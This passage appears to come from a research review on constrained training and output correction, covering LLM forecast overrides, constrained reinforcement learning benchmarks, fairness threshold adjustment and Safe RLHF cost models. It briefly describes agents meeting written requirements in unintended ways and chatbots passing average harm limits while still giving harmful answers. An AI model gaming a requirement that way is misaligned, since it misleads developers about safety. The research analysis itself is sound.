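In a test on ticket sales for one Chinese air route, the system forecast 23 days around the Spring Festival of 2026. The language model overrode the forecast twice, once for the run-up and once for the holiday, based on what had happened around the same lunar dates in earlier years. During the holiday, the system's average error was 102, compared with 857 for the unadjusted forecast and 507 for Prophet, a statistical program that Liao and colleagues had fitted with holiday information. Prophet applied a fairly uniform holiday effect and underestimated how far sales would fall.

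Prophet's holiday information works much like a planner's flag, and it did worse than changes made specifically for these dates, which suggests that crude flags can be inadequate. The sales data went back only to January 2024, so they included only two earlier Spring Festivals. But the comparison covered only one route and one holiday, and a model with separate flags for the run-up and for each day of the holiday might have done better.

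The restrictions on the language model make every change traceable and reversible, but they don't test whether a permitted change is sensible, so a badly mistaken override can pass every check. To guard against such mistakes, the system later compares its changes with actual sales and stores a note about what went wrong for use in similar situations. A correction to one forecast can then influence later ones, and so can any error in the note.

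*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) separates the judgment from the number, much as Dawes recommended. For each factor, such as a promotion or the weather, a language model first chooses one of five labels, from a strong downward effect to a strong upward one. It then uses all the labels together to set the size of the adjustment. Once the actual figures are known, the system generates alternative sets of labels and tests which would have produced the best adjustment. It stores the best set as an example only if the adjustment would have improved on the original forecast.

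JudgeCast improved on its starting forecasts in all seven data sets, which covered electricity prices, electricity demand and shop sales. On shop sales, it reduced the average error by 9 per cent and the average squared error by 29 per cent, which suggests that it helped most with large misses. Some of the gain came from new information, because the starting forecasts used only past values, not promotions or weather. Kwon and colleagues compared versions of their system and found that explicit labels could improve the adjustment. They caution that labels can produce an accurate forecast even if they misdescribe the factors' effects. For example, if rain and a promotion push sales in opposite directions, errors in their estimated effects can cancel out.

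### Events with no past examples

A flag is useless the first time an event occurs, because the model has no past cases from which to estimate its effect. If a competitor's factory burns down, a planner can add a variable for factory fires, but its estimated effect will be undefined or zero, so she has to enter her own estimate. Psychologists call such rare and decisive facts broken-leg cues, after the example of someone who goes to the cinema every week but won't go today because of a broken leg.

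After the first occurrence, the choice depends on how much the effect varies and how good the planner's guesses are. Suppose promotions differ in their effects with a standard deviation of 150 units. If the model forecasts the next effect as the average of $n$ past ones, its typical error is

$$150\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

That is 212 units with one past promotion, 184 with two and 173 with three, and it never falls below 150. The planner in the earlier example, whose guesses are typically 224 units off, should switch to a flag after a single promotion. A colleague with better information about each promotion, who is typically 180 units off, should keep adjusting by hand until there are three past promotions. A planner who is typically less than 150 units off should never rely on the flag alone, because she must know something about each promotion that the flag leaves out.

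*Human judgment* recommends confining human adjustments to exceptional cases where the model is clearly incomplete. It also mentions information that is hard to turn into a variable, such as a salesperson's impression of customers' mood. For very important forecasts, it advises companies to average several independent judgments. These precautions suit one-off events well, because there are no past events of the same kind to use in correcting a planner's guess.

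New products are a less extreme case. They have no sales history, but the experts who forecast them usually have a record of earlier forecasts. Nair and Huchzermeier (2024), in *Predictably Unpredictable?*, studied seasonal products that a company upgrades every season. Such products often run out of stock, so their past sales are an unreliable guide to demand for the next range. A model could still learn from earlier seasons roughly how much weight to give the experts' forecasts. There is no such record for the first factory fire, but if the planner logs the event along with her override, the model will have one example when the next fire occurs.

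## Benchmark tests of hand-written requirements

A planner who flags a promotion leaves the model to work out its effect on sales, but a video-game designer usually wants to specify the result, for example that a character almost never walks into lava. Roy and colleagues, working with the game company Ubisoft, ran an early and unusually clear test of whether constraints make such requirements easier to state.

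### Penalties compared with stated frequencies

In a test by Roy and colleagues, an agent had to cross an arena to a green tile while looking at a marker at least 90 per cent of the time, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99 per cent of the time. The researchers first tried the usual approach, which rewards the agent for reaching the tile and subtracts a penalty for each moment it breaks a requirement. They tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination.

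| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many (all 7 met the requirement) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking to a tile, so almost any marker penalty worked. Lava lies in the agent's way, so the size of the lava penalty mattered a great deal. The lava penalty was 20 times the marker penalty in one of the two successful runs and 4 times in the other. A designer who knew only that lava was the more serious problem could not have guessed either pair of penalties.

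A finer search might have found good penalties for all three requirements, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge can shorten the search. But with seven values per penalty, adding a fourth requirement would bring the total to 2,401 runs.

In the constrained version, the designer gives each event a yes-or-no cost and a maximum frequency: 10 per cent of the time for looking away, 1 per cent for lava and 1 per cent for low energy. The Lagrangian method then finds the weights. The designer can also require an event instead of forbidding it, just by swapping the ones and zeros in its cost. Turning an ordinary penalty into a bonus can have side effects, because an agent may put off finishing the task if it receives a bonus at every step, or hurry to end the episode if it receives a penalty at every step.

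Roy and colleagues tested this method with up to five requirements, adding a speed limit and a rule that the agent stay on the ground at least 60 per cent of the time. When they imposed the requirements one at a time, the agent met each of them and still reached the tile. With all five together, it met them but failed the task entirely. It had settled into behaviour that met the requirements and could not learn to reach the tile without breaking some of them on the way.

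They fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the tile in 99 per cent of episodes. The agent then met the other five requirements and did the task. It learned even faster when the weight on the sixth requirement also applied to the main reward, which gives the agent credit for getting closer to the tile. The method also worked in a much larger game world with buildings, mountains and jump-pads, with four requirements and a lower success target of 80 per cent. Training there took up to 50 million steps instead of 10 million.

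The reward alone was too weak to get the agent to the tile when it also had to follow five strict rules. Any designer would have taken the sixth requirement, reaching the tile, for granted because the reward already encouraged it.

In another experiment, they gave the agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for the first 7.5 million steps, and then replaced it with one it could follow. With ordinary multipliers, performance collapsed, which shows that a mistaken requirement can harm more than the behaviour it targets. With the rescaled multipliers described earlier, training stayed stable.

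The two halves of the study are not perfectly matched, because the penalty runs lasted 3 million steps, while the runs with five requirements lasted 10 million and had the success requirement as extra help. The results are good evidence that stated frequencies save designers a long search, but weaker evidence that no set of penalties would have worked. Roy and colleagues also expect written thresholds to spare people the work of giving demonstrations or constant feedback, but did not test this. Both halves started from general requirements, and nobody corrected the agent's individual actions.

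Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, found a similar pattern outside reinforcement learning. They required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, both as fixed penalties and as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier. None of the fixed penalties came within a percentage point of the target. A penalty of 1 gave an average of 54 per cent, and the next value up, 2.15, gave 75 per cent or more. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes reached the target. The constrained classifier was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the classifier trained with the nearest penalty that met the requirement.

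Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid would probably have contained a penalty that worked. But a poor penalty changes the training target, rather than just making training slower or less stable as a poor step size does.

### Strict limits on Safety Gymnasium

Roy and colleagues' designers could tolerate some contact with lava, but robots that work near people may have to avoid violations entirely. Most recent tests of constrained training use simulated robots, usually in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of tasks that reward a robot for moving or reaching a goal. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), the benchmark tracks violations as a "cost", which increases by one for each time step above a speed limit or each collision with an obstacle. Researchers commonly require the average cost to stay below 25 per episode.

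Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the limit at zero instead, arguing that no number of collisions with people is acceptable. They compared their method with ten others on seven tasks and reported the share of episodes without a violation, along with a "safe reward", the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

At each update, the paper's method, SB-TRPO, calculates the largest cut in cost that a small change to the policy could achieve. It then looks for the change that earns the most reward while achieving at least a fixed fraction of that cut, 75 per cent in the main tests. If the largest possible cut is 8 units, the change must achieve at least 6. An older method called CPO aims for the full cut whenever it cannot meet the cost limit immediately, and does not take reward into account until it can. The table compares both with PPO-Lagrangian, which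 adds a Lagrange multiplier to a standard learning algorithm. Each cell gives the share of violation-free episodes, followed by the safe reward.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 86%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 58%, 510 | 100%, 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 57%, 18 | 99%, −3.8 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 59%, −0.29 | 77%, −1.2 |
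| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 65%, −0.13 | 93%, −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 47%, 1.3 | 86%, −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 45%, 1.2 | 82%, −0.73 |

On the first three tasks, SB-TRPO came close to meeting the written requirement. On the last four, which involve pushing objects or reaching goals among many hazards, no method came close. The best violation-free shares on those four tasks, across all eleven methods, were between 84 and 93 per cent, but in every case the method that achieved them had a negative safe reward, which means its robots avoided violations largely by failing at their task.

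SB-TRPO also gives up a substantial amount of reward. On Point Goal it earned an average of 2.4 before any adjustment for safety, about a third of the 7.2 earned by a method called CUP, but only 15 per cent of CUP's episodes on that task were free of violations. On Car Goal, SB-TRPO earned 2.1 and CUP earned 6.1, which is a similar ratio. CUP was also supposed to meet the zero limit, so its reward is only a rough guide to what a robot could earn by ignoring safety.

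These figures also show that the usual limit, an average cost of 25, is lenient. SB-TRPO met it on Point Goal with an average cost of 18, although nearly a third of its episodes contained a violation. Those episodes must have had an average cost of about 56.

Wagner and colleagues also retrained the older methods with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, as expected from the earlier arithmetic, the robots reached the limit and became much less safe, with little extra reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

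When the limit is zero, a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall, because costs are never negative and so a robot can never be strictly below the limit. The robot may stay unsafe for a long time if the multiplier starts too low, and the multiplier cannot come back down if it climbs too high. Results under PPO-Lagrangian also depended heavily on chance. On Hopper Velocity, the violation-free share had a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, so developers who wrote the same requirement could have ended up with very different robots.

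In theory SB-TRPO avoids this, since Wagner and colleagues prove that, in finite problems and with exact updates, it converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. In practice, raising the required fraction from 60 to 90 per cent made the robots safer but lowered their reward, in a nearly linear trade-off. Developers therefore still choose how to balance safety against reward, even though the written requirement does not allow such a trade-off. Because robots remain unsafe on the harder tasks, Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when robots are deployed.

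Other recent tests had similar results. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that results on eight safety tasks were highly sensitive to the multiplier. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two methods that respond to each unsafe step rather than to the episode's total. On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, both methods had substantially fewer violations than unconstrained training and kept a competitive reward.

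In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster set of simulated tasks and used it to test seven safe-learning methods with the usual limit of 25. They trained each method ten times, for 500 million steps, and no method was best across all the tasks. Learning to act safely from camera images, as many real robots would have to, remained largely unsolved. Tomilin and colleagues cite Roy and colleagues for the view that people often find constraints easier to state than rewards. Their results suggest that, on hard tasks, getting a robot to satisfy a requirement is now much harder than stating it.

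Few of these tests apply several requirements at once, as the hardest part of Roy and colleagues' experiment did. *CORMA* (2026) comes closer, with robots that have to avoid collisions or boundaries while staying below a maximum speed and, in the harder version, above a minimum speed.

### Changing the thresholds of a finished model

In every case so far, people applied the requirement during training. For some systems, they can instead apply the same requirement to a finished model, and a large study of fair classification suggests that this often works at least as well.

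The requirement here is error-rate parity. Suppose a model predicts who has a high income. It correctly identifies 80 per cent of the high earners in group A and 60 per cent of those in group B. It also wrongly labels as high earners 10 per cent of the other people in group A and 5 per cent of those in group B. The gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points, and the larger one counts as the violation. A developer can train a new model under a limit on that gap, or keep the existing model and lower the score at which it labels someone in group B a high earner. If the model then identifies 72 per cent of group B's high earners and wrongly labels 9 per cent of the others, the violation falls to 8 points.

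Researchers proposed this kind of threshold adjustment in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, suspected that many of those comparisons were unfair for two reasons. The newer methods often started from different underlying models, so a better result might only reflect a better model. They also usually left a small gap between groups, whereas researchers set the thresholds to eliminate the gap entirely, which reduces accuracy more.

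To put the methods on an equal footing, Cruz and Hardt reversed the adjustment, which they call unprocessing. They used five prediction tasks based on US census data, with up to 2.3 million people each, and a survey of medical spending. For each test they went through four steps:

1. Train 1,000 models, using 20 algorithms with 50 settings each. Some algorithms ignored fairness, some altered the data beforehand and some imposed the requirement during training.
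2. For every model, including the constrained ones, find the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy when fairness does not matter. This brings out the accuracy that a constraint may have hidden.
3. Take the single most accurate model and adjust its thresholds to meet the fairness requirement at every level of strictness.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models, using people whom neither training nor adjustment had included.

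They ran 11 such tests, with 11,000 models in total. In every test, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of statistical error. The requirement was often demanding. For example, on the income task with four racial groups, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 percentage points before adjustment.

An older theorem explains much of this. If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of each person's chances, adjusting its thresholds gives nearly the best result that any model could achieve under error-rate parity. When a score already reflects everything the data reveal about a person, training under a constraint can only change whether that person is above the threshold, and a developer can do that directly by moving the threshold.

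The theorem does not cover every measure of error, and there are known counterexamples. Cruz and Hardt did not encounter these in their tests, and they think this is because gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, probably produces nearly ideal scores from tables of data. They did not test images or text, where models may be further from ideal. Group thresholds also require data on each person's group at the time of the decision. If the gap between groups must be exactly zero, the system may have to make some decisions at random, but allowing a small gap can remove that need.

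Fairness methods did have some value. In three of the five census tasks, an algorithm designed for fairness produced the most accurate underlying model. That accuracy appeared only after the fairness requirement was lifted, so the algorithm must have helped by producing better scores. One possible reason is extra computation, because one of the training methods took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

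This comparison is unusually useful for judging when to apply a requirement, because the same people could write the same limit in both cases and the only difference is whether it acts during training or afterwards. It provides no evidence for correcting outputs one at a time, since a group threshold, like a filter, is a general requirement.

The lesson does not apply easily to Roy and colleagues' agent. A classifier's decision about one person does not affect which person comes next, so a developer can change some decisions and leave the rest alone. But an agent that has learned to walk straight across lava needs a different route, because blocking the step onto the lava would leave it standing at the edge. A "shield" can replace unsafe actions as they arise, much like the rule-checking program described earlier. However, Wagner and colleagues point out that shields typically need an accurate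 model of the robot's surroundings and can take a lot of computation to run.

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints over fixed penalties. They do not compare constraints with adjusted thresholds, so their argument does not contradict Cruz and Hardt's result. But they recommend penalties for mere preferences, where no clear threshold exists.

### When the requirement itself is wrong

All these tests measure success by the same requirement the researchers imposed, so an agent can score perfectly even when the requirement is mistaken. Roy and colleagues' agent counted as looking at the marker whenever the marker was inside a fixed cone in front of the agent. If the designer wanted the agent to seem attentive, one that kept the marker at the edge of the cone would disappoint players and still meet the 90 per cent requirement.

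The cost limits in robot benchmarks are based on even less human judgment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* describes it as standard practice to set each task's limit according to its difficulty, so that comparisons between methods are informative. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but the limits don't reflect anyone's view of how many collisions are tolerable, so meeting them is no evidence that a robot is safe enough.

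The fairness tests assume that developers should equalise error rates and that the recorded outcomes are correct. Cruz and Hardt state that they do not address the first assumption, and they mention critics who would use error rates only to diagnose problems. The second assumption matters most when the outcomes are themselves human judgments. Suppose 100 people in one group deserve a promotion, but prejudiced managers recorded only 70 of them as deserving it. A model that correctly identified 80 per cent of the recorded cases would find 56 people. If it rejected the 30 people wrongly recorded as undeserving, its true success rate would be 56 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in a group with accurate records. Whether developers had constrained training or corrected the outputs, the test would show equal treatment because the measured rate would be 80 per cent in both groups.

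Written limits make it easier to spot when a developer quietly relaxes a requirement. As Ramirez and colleagues argue, a developer under pressure to improve performance can lower a penalty and call it tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 2 to 4 per cent is a visible change that others can question. Written limits do not help reviewers spot a prejudice or misunderstanding that they all share.

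People can correct a mistaken requirement faster when it applies to a model's outputs than when it is part of training. If a company that adjusts decision thresholds finds that its permitted gap was too wide, it can calculate new thresholds from the same model and stop using the old ones immediately. A studio that trained an agent under the wrong frequency requirement may have to train it again, for up to 50 million steps in a world as large as the one Roy and colleagues used.

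## Safety limits learned from human labels

A simple program can count how often a game character steps into lava, but it cannot recognise a harmful chatbot answer. Developers can use people's labels to train a model to recognise harm, then limit the harm it detects. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced this approach for chatbots, and many later papers start from its design.

### Separate labels for help and harm

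In ordinary preference labelling, an annotator comparing instructions for a crime with a refusal has to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the two separately. Annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse. They then ranked pairs of answers for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness, so the instructions could rank above the refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

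The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and the safety marks train a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. For a pair in which annotators ranked answer $w$ as more harmful than answer $l$, the cost model's loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(C_w - C_l)\;-\;\ln\sigma(s_w C_w)\;-\;\ln\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here $C$ is an answer's cost, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s$ is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is small when the more harmful answer has a clearly higher cost. The other two terms are small when harmful answers have costs above zero and safe answers have costs below it.

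Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1. The loss is 0.05 for the comparison between them plus 0.13 and 0.31 for their safety labels, which totals 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, since it depends only on the difference, but raises the total to 2.18 because the safe answer's cost is now well above zero. Only the safety labels therefore give information about where zero should be, and a limit on cost has no clear meaning without them.

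In the last stage, training raises the chatbot's average reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps its average cost below a threshold. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They would have preferred to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero, but considered that too hard with reinforcement learning.

### What the separation and the limit each added

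Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that often gave harmful answers. In each of three rounds, they collected new answers and labels, retrained the reward and cost models, and used both models to train the chatbot. From the second round, researchers also attacked the chatbot and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators marked harmful fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent. Human evaluators also rated the final chatbot above Alpaca-7B, by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps mean evaluators would prefer it about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

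Some of this improvement comes from the new labels and prompts, but two further comparisons isolate parts of the design. One tested the effect of asking about helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators instead gave a single overall preference for answers from the first round, and the researchers used these labels for ordinary training. Annotators agreed with each other 62 per cent of the time on these labels, compared with 69 per cent on separate helpfulness labels and 67 per cent on safety labels. This training made the chatbot more helpful, but improved its harmlessness much less than the full method did.

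To test the limit, the researchers replaced it with a fixed penalty, keeping the separate models but subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. They tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred the constrained method's results. A finer search might have narrowed the gap. The comparison supports limits over fixed penalties, but it doesn't show that limits are better than labels, because both versions learned from the same labels.

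### Harm hidden by an average

A chatbot can meet a limit on its average harm score and still give harmful answers. For example, if scores above zero mean harmful, two answers scoring −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method counts only scores above zero, so very safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. The penalty grows, up to a cap, as long as any answers in a training batch are harmful, and it never falls.

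| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Answers within the cost limit | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| | Rectified | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Demonstrations only | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| | Rectified | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

With Alpaca-7B, the two methods reached similar average costs, but the rectified method produced fewer than half as many answers over the limit. It also slightly raised the average helpfulness score, while Safe RLHF lowered it. GPT-4's evaluations are better evidence, because the cost model that produced the other two columns was also used in the rectified training. GPT-4 evaluated a partly different set of prompts, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the cost model's. Still, it classified nearly half of the answers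 from the Alpaca version of Safe RLHF as unsafe, which is a reason not to treat a low learned cost as proof of safety.

### Fixed penalties and a disputed cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the changing multiplier, which can make training unstable, and to how the cost model learns from comparisons. Five safe answers to one prompt form ten pairs, and in each pair the model has to score one answer as more harmful. They argue that these ten comparisons can outweigh the five "safe" labels and push a safe answer's score above zero.

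The objection depends on how many times the loss counts each safety mark. If all five costs start at zero, the least safe answer's four comparisons push its cost up with a combined gradient of 2, while a single safety mark pushes it down with a gradient of 0.5. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published counts both answers' marks in every pair, so this answer's mark counts four times and also pushes the cost down with a gradient of 2. With this loss, no safe answer ends up with a cost above zero if the marks agree with the rankings and the model can score each answer freely. The problem can arise if developers count each mark only once.

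There is stronger evidence that the original cost model misclassifies harmless answers. The model scored advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the answer mentioned lock-picking. Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement on 2,500 answers that people had marked only as safe or unsafe. Of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF chatbot, the original model accepted 94 and the replacement accepted 786. Human experts confirmed that 714 of those 786 were safe.

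Pandit and colleagues also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. In the earlier example of a chatbot with behaviours A and B, no fixed penalty on all violations singled out the right mixture. A penalty on the excess alone singles it out at any value above 3/7, because using A more often raises reward minus penalty up to the limit and lowers it beyond. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess as small as developers want. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 10, a penalty of 100 keeps the average cost at most 0.1 above the limit.

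Over 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new chatbot to the Safe RLHF one 677 to 455 for harmlessness and 602 to 503 for helpfulness. These totals reflect the combined effect of the new cost model and the new penalty. The safety limit still applies only to an average.

### Guarantees and cheaper training

None of these methods shows how likely a chatbot is to break its limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this. They set some prompts aside and train the chatbot under a deliberately strict version of the limit. They then calculate an upper bound on its average cost from $m$ answers to the reserved prompts:

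$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of those answers, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ depends on the confidence developers want. They release the chatbot only if the bound is within the limit. If the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5, then at 90 per cent confidence the bound is just above zero with 1,000 answers, so the chatbot fails. With 4,000 answers, the bound is −0.10 and the chatbot passes.

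In 30 trials with a small model, every chatbot passed and stayed within the limit on a large separate set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. In a second test with one run per threshold, the new method met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

This guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores, and only while users' prompts resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons, without the safety marks. Their limit of zero therefore does not correspond to any annotator's boundary between safe and harmful, so a model can pass a statistically sound test against the wrong limit.

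Safe RLHF also needs a lot of memory, because developers must train a reward model and a cost model as well as the chatbot. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the number of trained models from three to two. They first train one chatbot on helpfulness comparisons with direct preference optimization. They then use the changes in its probabilities in place of a reward model while training the final chatbot on the harm comparisons.

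Du and colleagues still need a way to find the level of cost. In their theory, several people mark each sampled answer as safe or unsafe, and the log-odds of an "unsafe" mark become its cost. An answer that three people in four mark unsafe has a cost of about 1.1, and one that divides opinion evenly has a cost of zero. This gives zero a clear meaning, but such labels are expensive, and the method saves memory rather than human effort. In their experiments, they either fixed the multiplier by hand or borrowed a cost model from Dai and colleagues. Their chatbots did better than the final Safe RLHF chatbot on TruthfulQA, but worse on the test prompts from the Safe RLHF data.

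Developers can apply a learned limit without retraining the chatbot. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use best-of-N selection, scoring each answer by its reward minus a multiple of its cost. They find the multiple by a simple search on a small set of prompts, and this limit, too, holds only on average. If the developers' threshold turns out to be wrong, they can repeat the search, much as a company can recalculate a classifier's decision thresholds.

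### Why the order of harms is not enough

Safety marks fix the zero point of the cost scale, but they don't show how far above zero the worst cases should be. Whether the average cost meets a limit depends on that distance. Suppose a robot's true cost is 10 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth, and the limit is 25. The average is 29, so the robot breaks the limit. A cost model that assigns −1 to each of the nine episodes and 5 to the tenth ranks them correctly and puts each on the correct side of zero. But its average is −0.4, so training treats the robot as safe.

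*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* argues that cost models based on the Bradley-Terry formula tend to make this mistake. The costs they learn have a roughly symmetric distribution, whereas real costs often have a long upper tail, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others. The paper proposes changing the loss so that training pushes the cost of an unsafe episode above a positive margin rather than just above zero. The table shows the true average cost of the trained robots on the three navigation tasks.

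| Task and true limit | Standard cost model | Cost model with a margin | Trained with the true costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Push, 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Button, 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

The standard model in this test used safety marks as well as comparisons, as Safe RLHF does, but its robots exceeded the true limits by 20 to 35 per cent. The errors were smaller on three tasks with speed limits. The margin lowered reward on all three navigation tasks, most noticeably on Push, where it fell from 4.1 to 3.2.

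The margin has to be the right size. At a value of 2 instead of 1, the robots became too cautious. The method can adjust the margin during training by comparing the share of episodes the cost model predicts to be unsafe with the share annotators mark unsafe. But it assumes annotators never make mistakes, and a few wrong marks could move the margin in the wrong direction.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by limiting the share of harmful answers instead of the average cost. This limit requires only a correct boundary between safe and harmful answers, which safety labels can provide, but it ignores how severe the harm is.

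### Safety inferred from mixed preferences

Separate harm labels are not always available. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study the case where people have different goals but all dislike unsafe behaviour, and give only one overall preference for each pair they compare. Lin and Brown prove that if everyone cares enough about safety, a reward model trained on enough of these labels scores every safe course of action above every unsafe one.

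The same reward model also learns the majority's preferences. In one simulation, the majority preferred a robot to stay still rather than run, and contributed ten times as many labels as the others. The learned reward favoured safe behaviour, but it also scored staying still too highly. A developer who reused it as a safety signal for a new task would discourage running even where running was safe.

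Lin and Brown's experiments also give a fairly clean measure of how much separate labels help. They used six simulated tasks and generated the preferences from known rewards. For each new task, they added a learned safety signal to a reward that ignored safety. The table compares the results with those from training on the task reward alone and from a system that knew the true safety rule.

| Source of the safety signal | Violations, compared with no safety signal | Task performance, compared with knowing the rule |
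|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of safety only | 1% | 104% |
| Mixed preferences, equal weight with the task | 5% | 82% |
| Mixed preferences, learned as separate behaviours | 2–3% | 92–93% |

The last row is Lin and Brown's own method. It learns a separate behaviour for each kind of preference it detects, then combines them to do the new task. When one group supplied most of the labels, this method's performance hardly changed, while the mixed reward did noticeably worse. The first row suggests that the extra question is worthwhile for developers who can ask annotators about harm directly.

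### How much of the labellers' bias passes through

A safety limit learned from labels is partly a training constraint and partly a direct correction of model outputs. In Safe RLHF, researchers set the 14 harm categories and the threshold as general requirements, but annotators' judgments of particular answers determined which ones scored as highly harmful. Asking annotators about harm separately from helpfulness prevents their liking for detailed answers from distorting the harm labels, but it doesn't correct biases in how they judge harm.

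Suppose annotators compare equally harmless answers in a regional dialect and in standard English, and rank the dialect answer as more harmful 55 per cent of the time. If the cost model learns this bias, it scores dialect answers 0.20 higher. Under the earlier formula, with an optimisation strength of 5 and a multiplier of 1, training cuts the share of dialect answers from 50 to 27 per cent. If developers then tighten the safety threshold and the multiplier rises to 2, the share falls to 12 per cent. A stricter limit can therefore increase the effect of the same labelling bias, even though nobody meant the limit to apply to dialect.

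The researchers' own views of harm also influenced the labels. Dai and colleagues tested 200 candidate annotators and kept about 70, all of whom had matched at least 90 per cent of the researchers' own answers. They also rejected batches of labels that matched their own judgments less than 90 per cent of the time. Like agreement between annotators, these checks cannot reveal a shared prejudice. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that insisting on complete agreement could have introduced more of their own bias.

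None of these studies measured how much bias passes from the labels into the trained system. Lin and Brown came closest by flipping labels at random. Safety got worse as they flipped more labels, while task performance hardly changed. However, random flips resemble careless mistakes rather than a prejudice the labelers share.

Researchers could test this directly by adding a known bias to the labels. They would start with answers that independent judges had already rated for harm, then change a set share of the harm labels, always against harmless answers in dialect. They would train one chatbot on single overall preferences and another with a separate cost model and a limit, and train a matching version of each on the unaltered labels. They would then divide the change in how often each chatbot used dialect by the change in the labels. In the example above, a bias of 5 percentage points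 in the labels changes the outputs by 23 points, a ratio of 4.6. Repeating the test at several thresholds would show whether stricter limits raise that ratio, and flipping the same number of labels at random would separate the effect of bias from that of noise.

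## Learning from corrected actions and edited text

A harm label marks an answer as bad but doesn't show a better one. Someone who takes over a robot's controls or rewrites a draft also supplies a better version, at the point where the system was going wrong. Several methods train the system to imitate these corrections, which assumes that people make good ones. Recent records of people correcting robots cast doubt on that assumption.

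### When people take over from a robot

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely as they supervised a simulated robot arm learning three object-handling tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of them. To judge those steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and a model that estimates how close any situation is to success.

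People rarely took over from the robot because of a single bad move. Its latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. On held-out recordings, a rule that predicted a takeover when progress stalled identified 61 per cent of actual takeovers, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the latest action. However, fewer than one in five of the progress rule's predictions were right. Since people wait before stepping in, the moment of a takeover is weak evidence about which action was the mistake.

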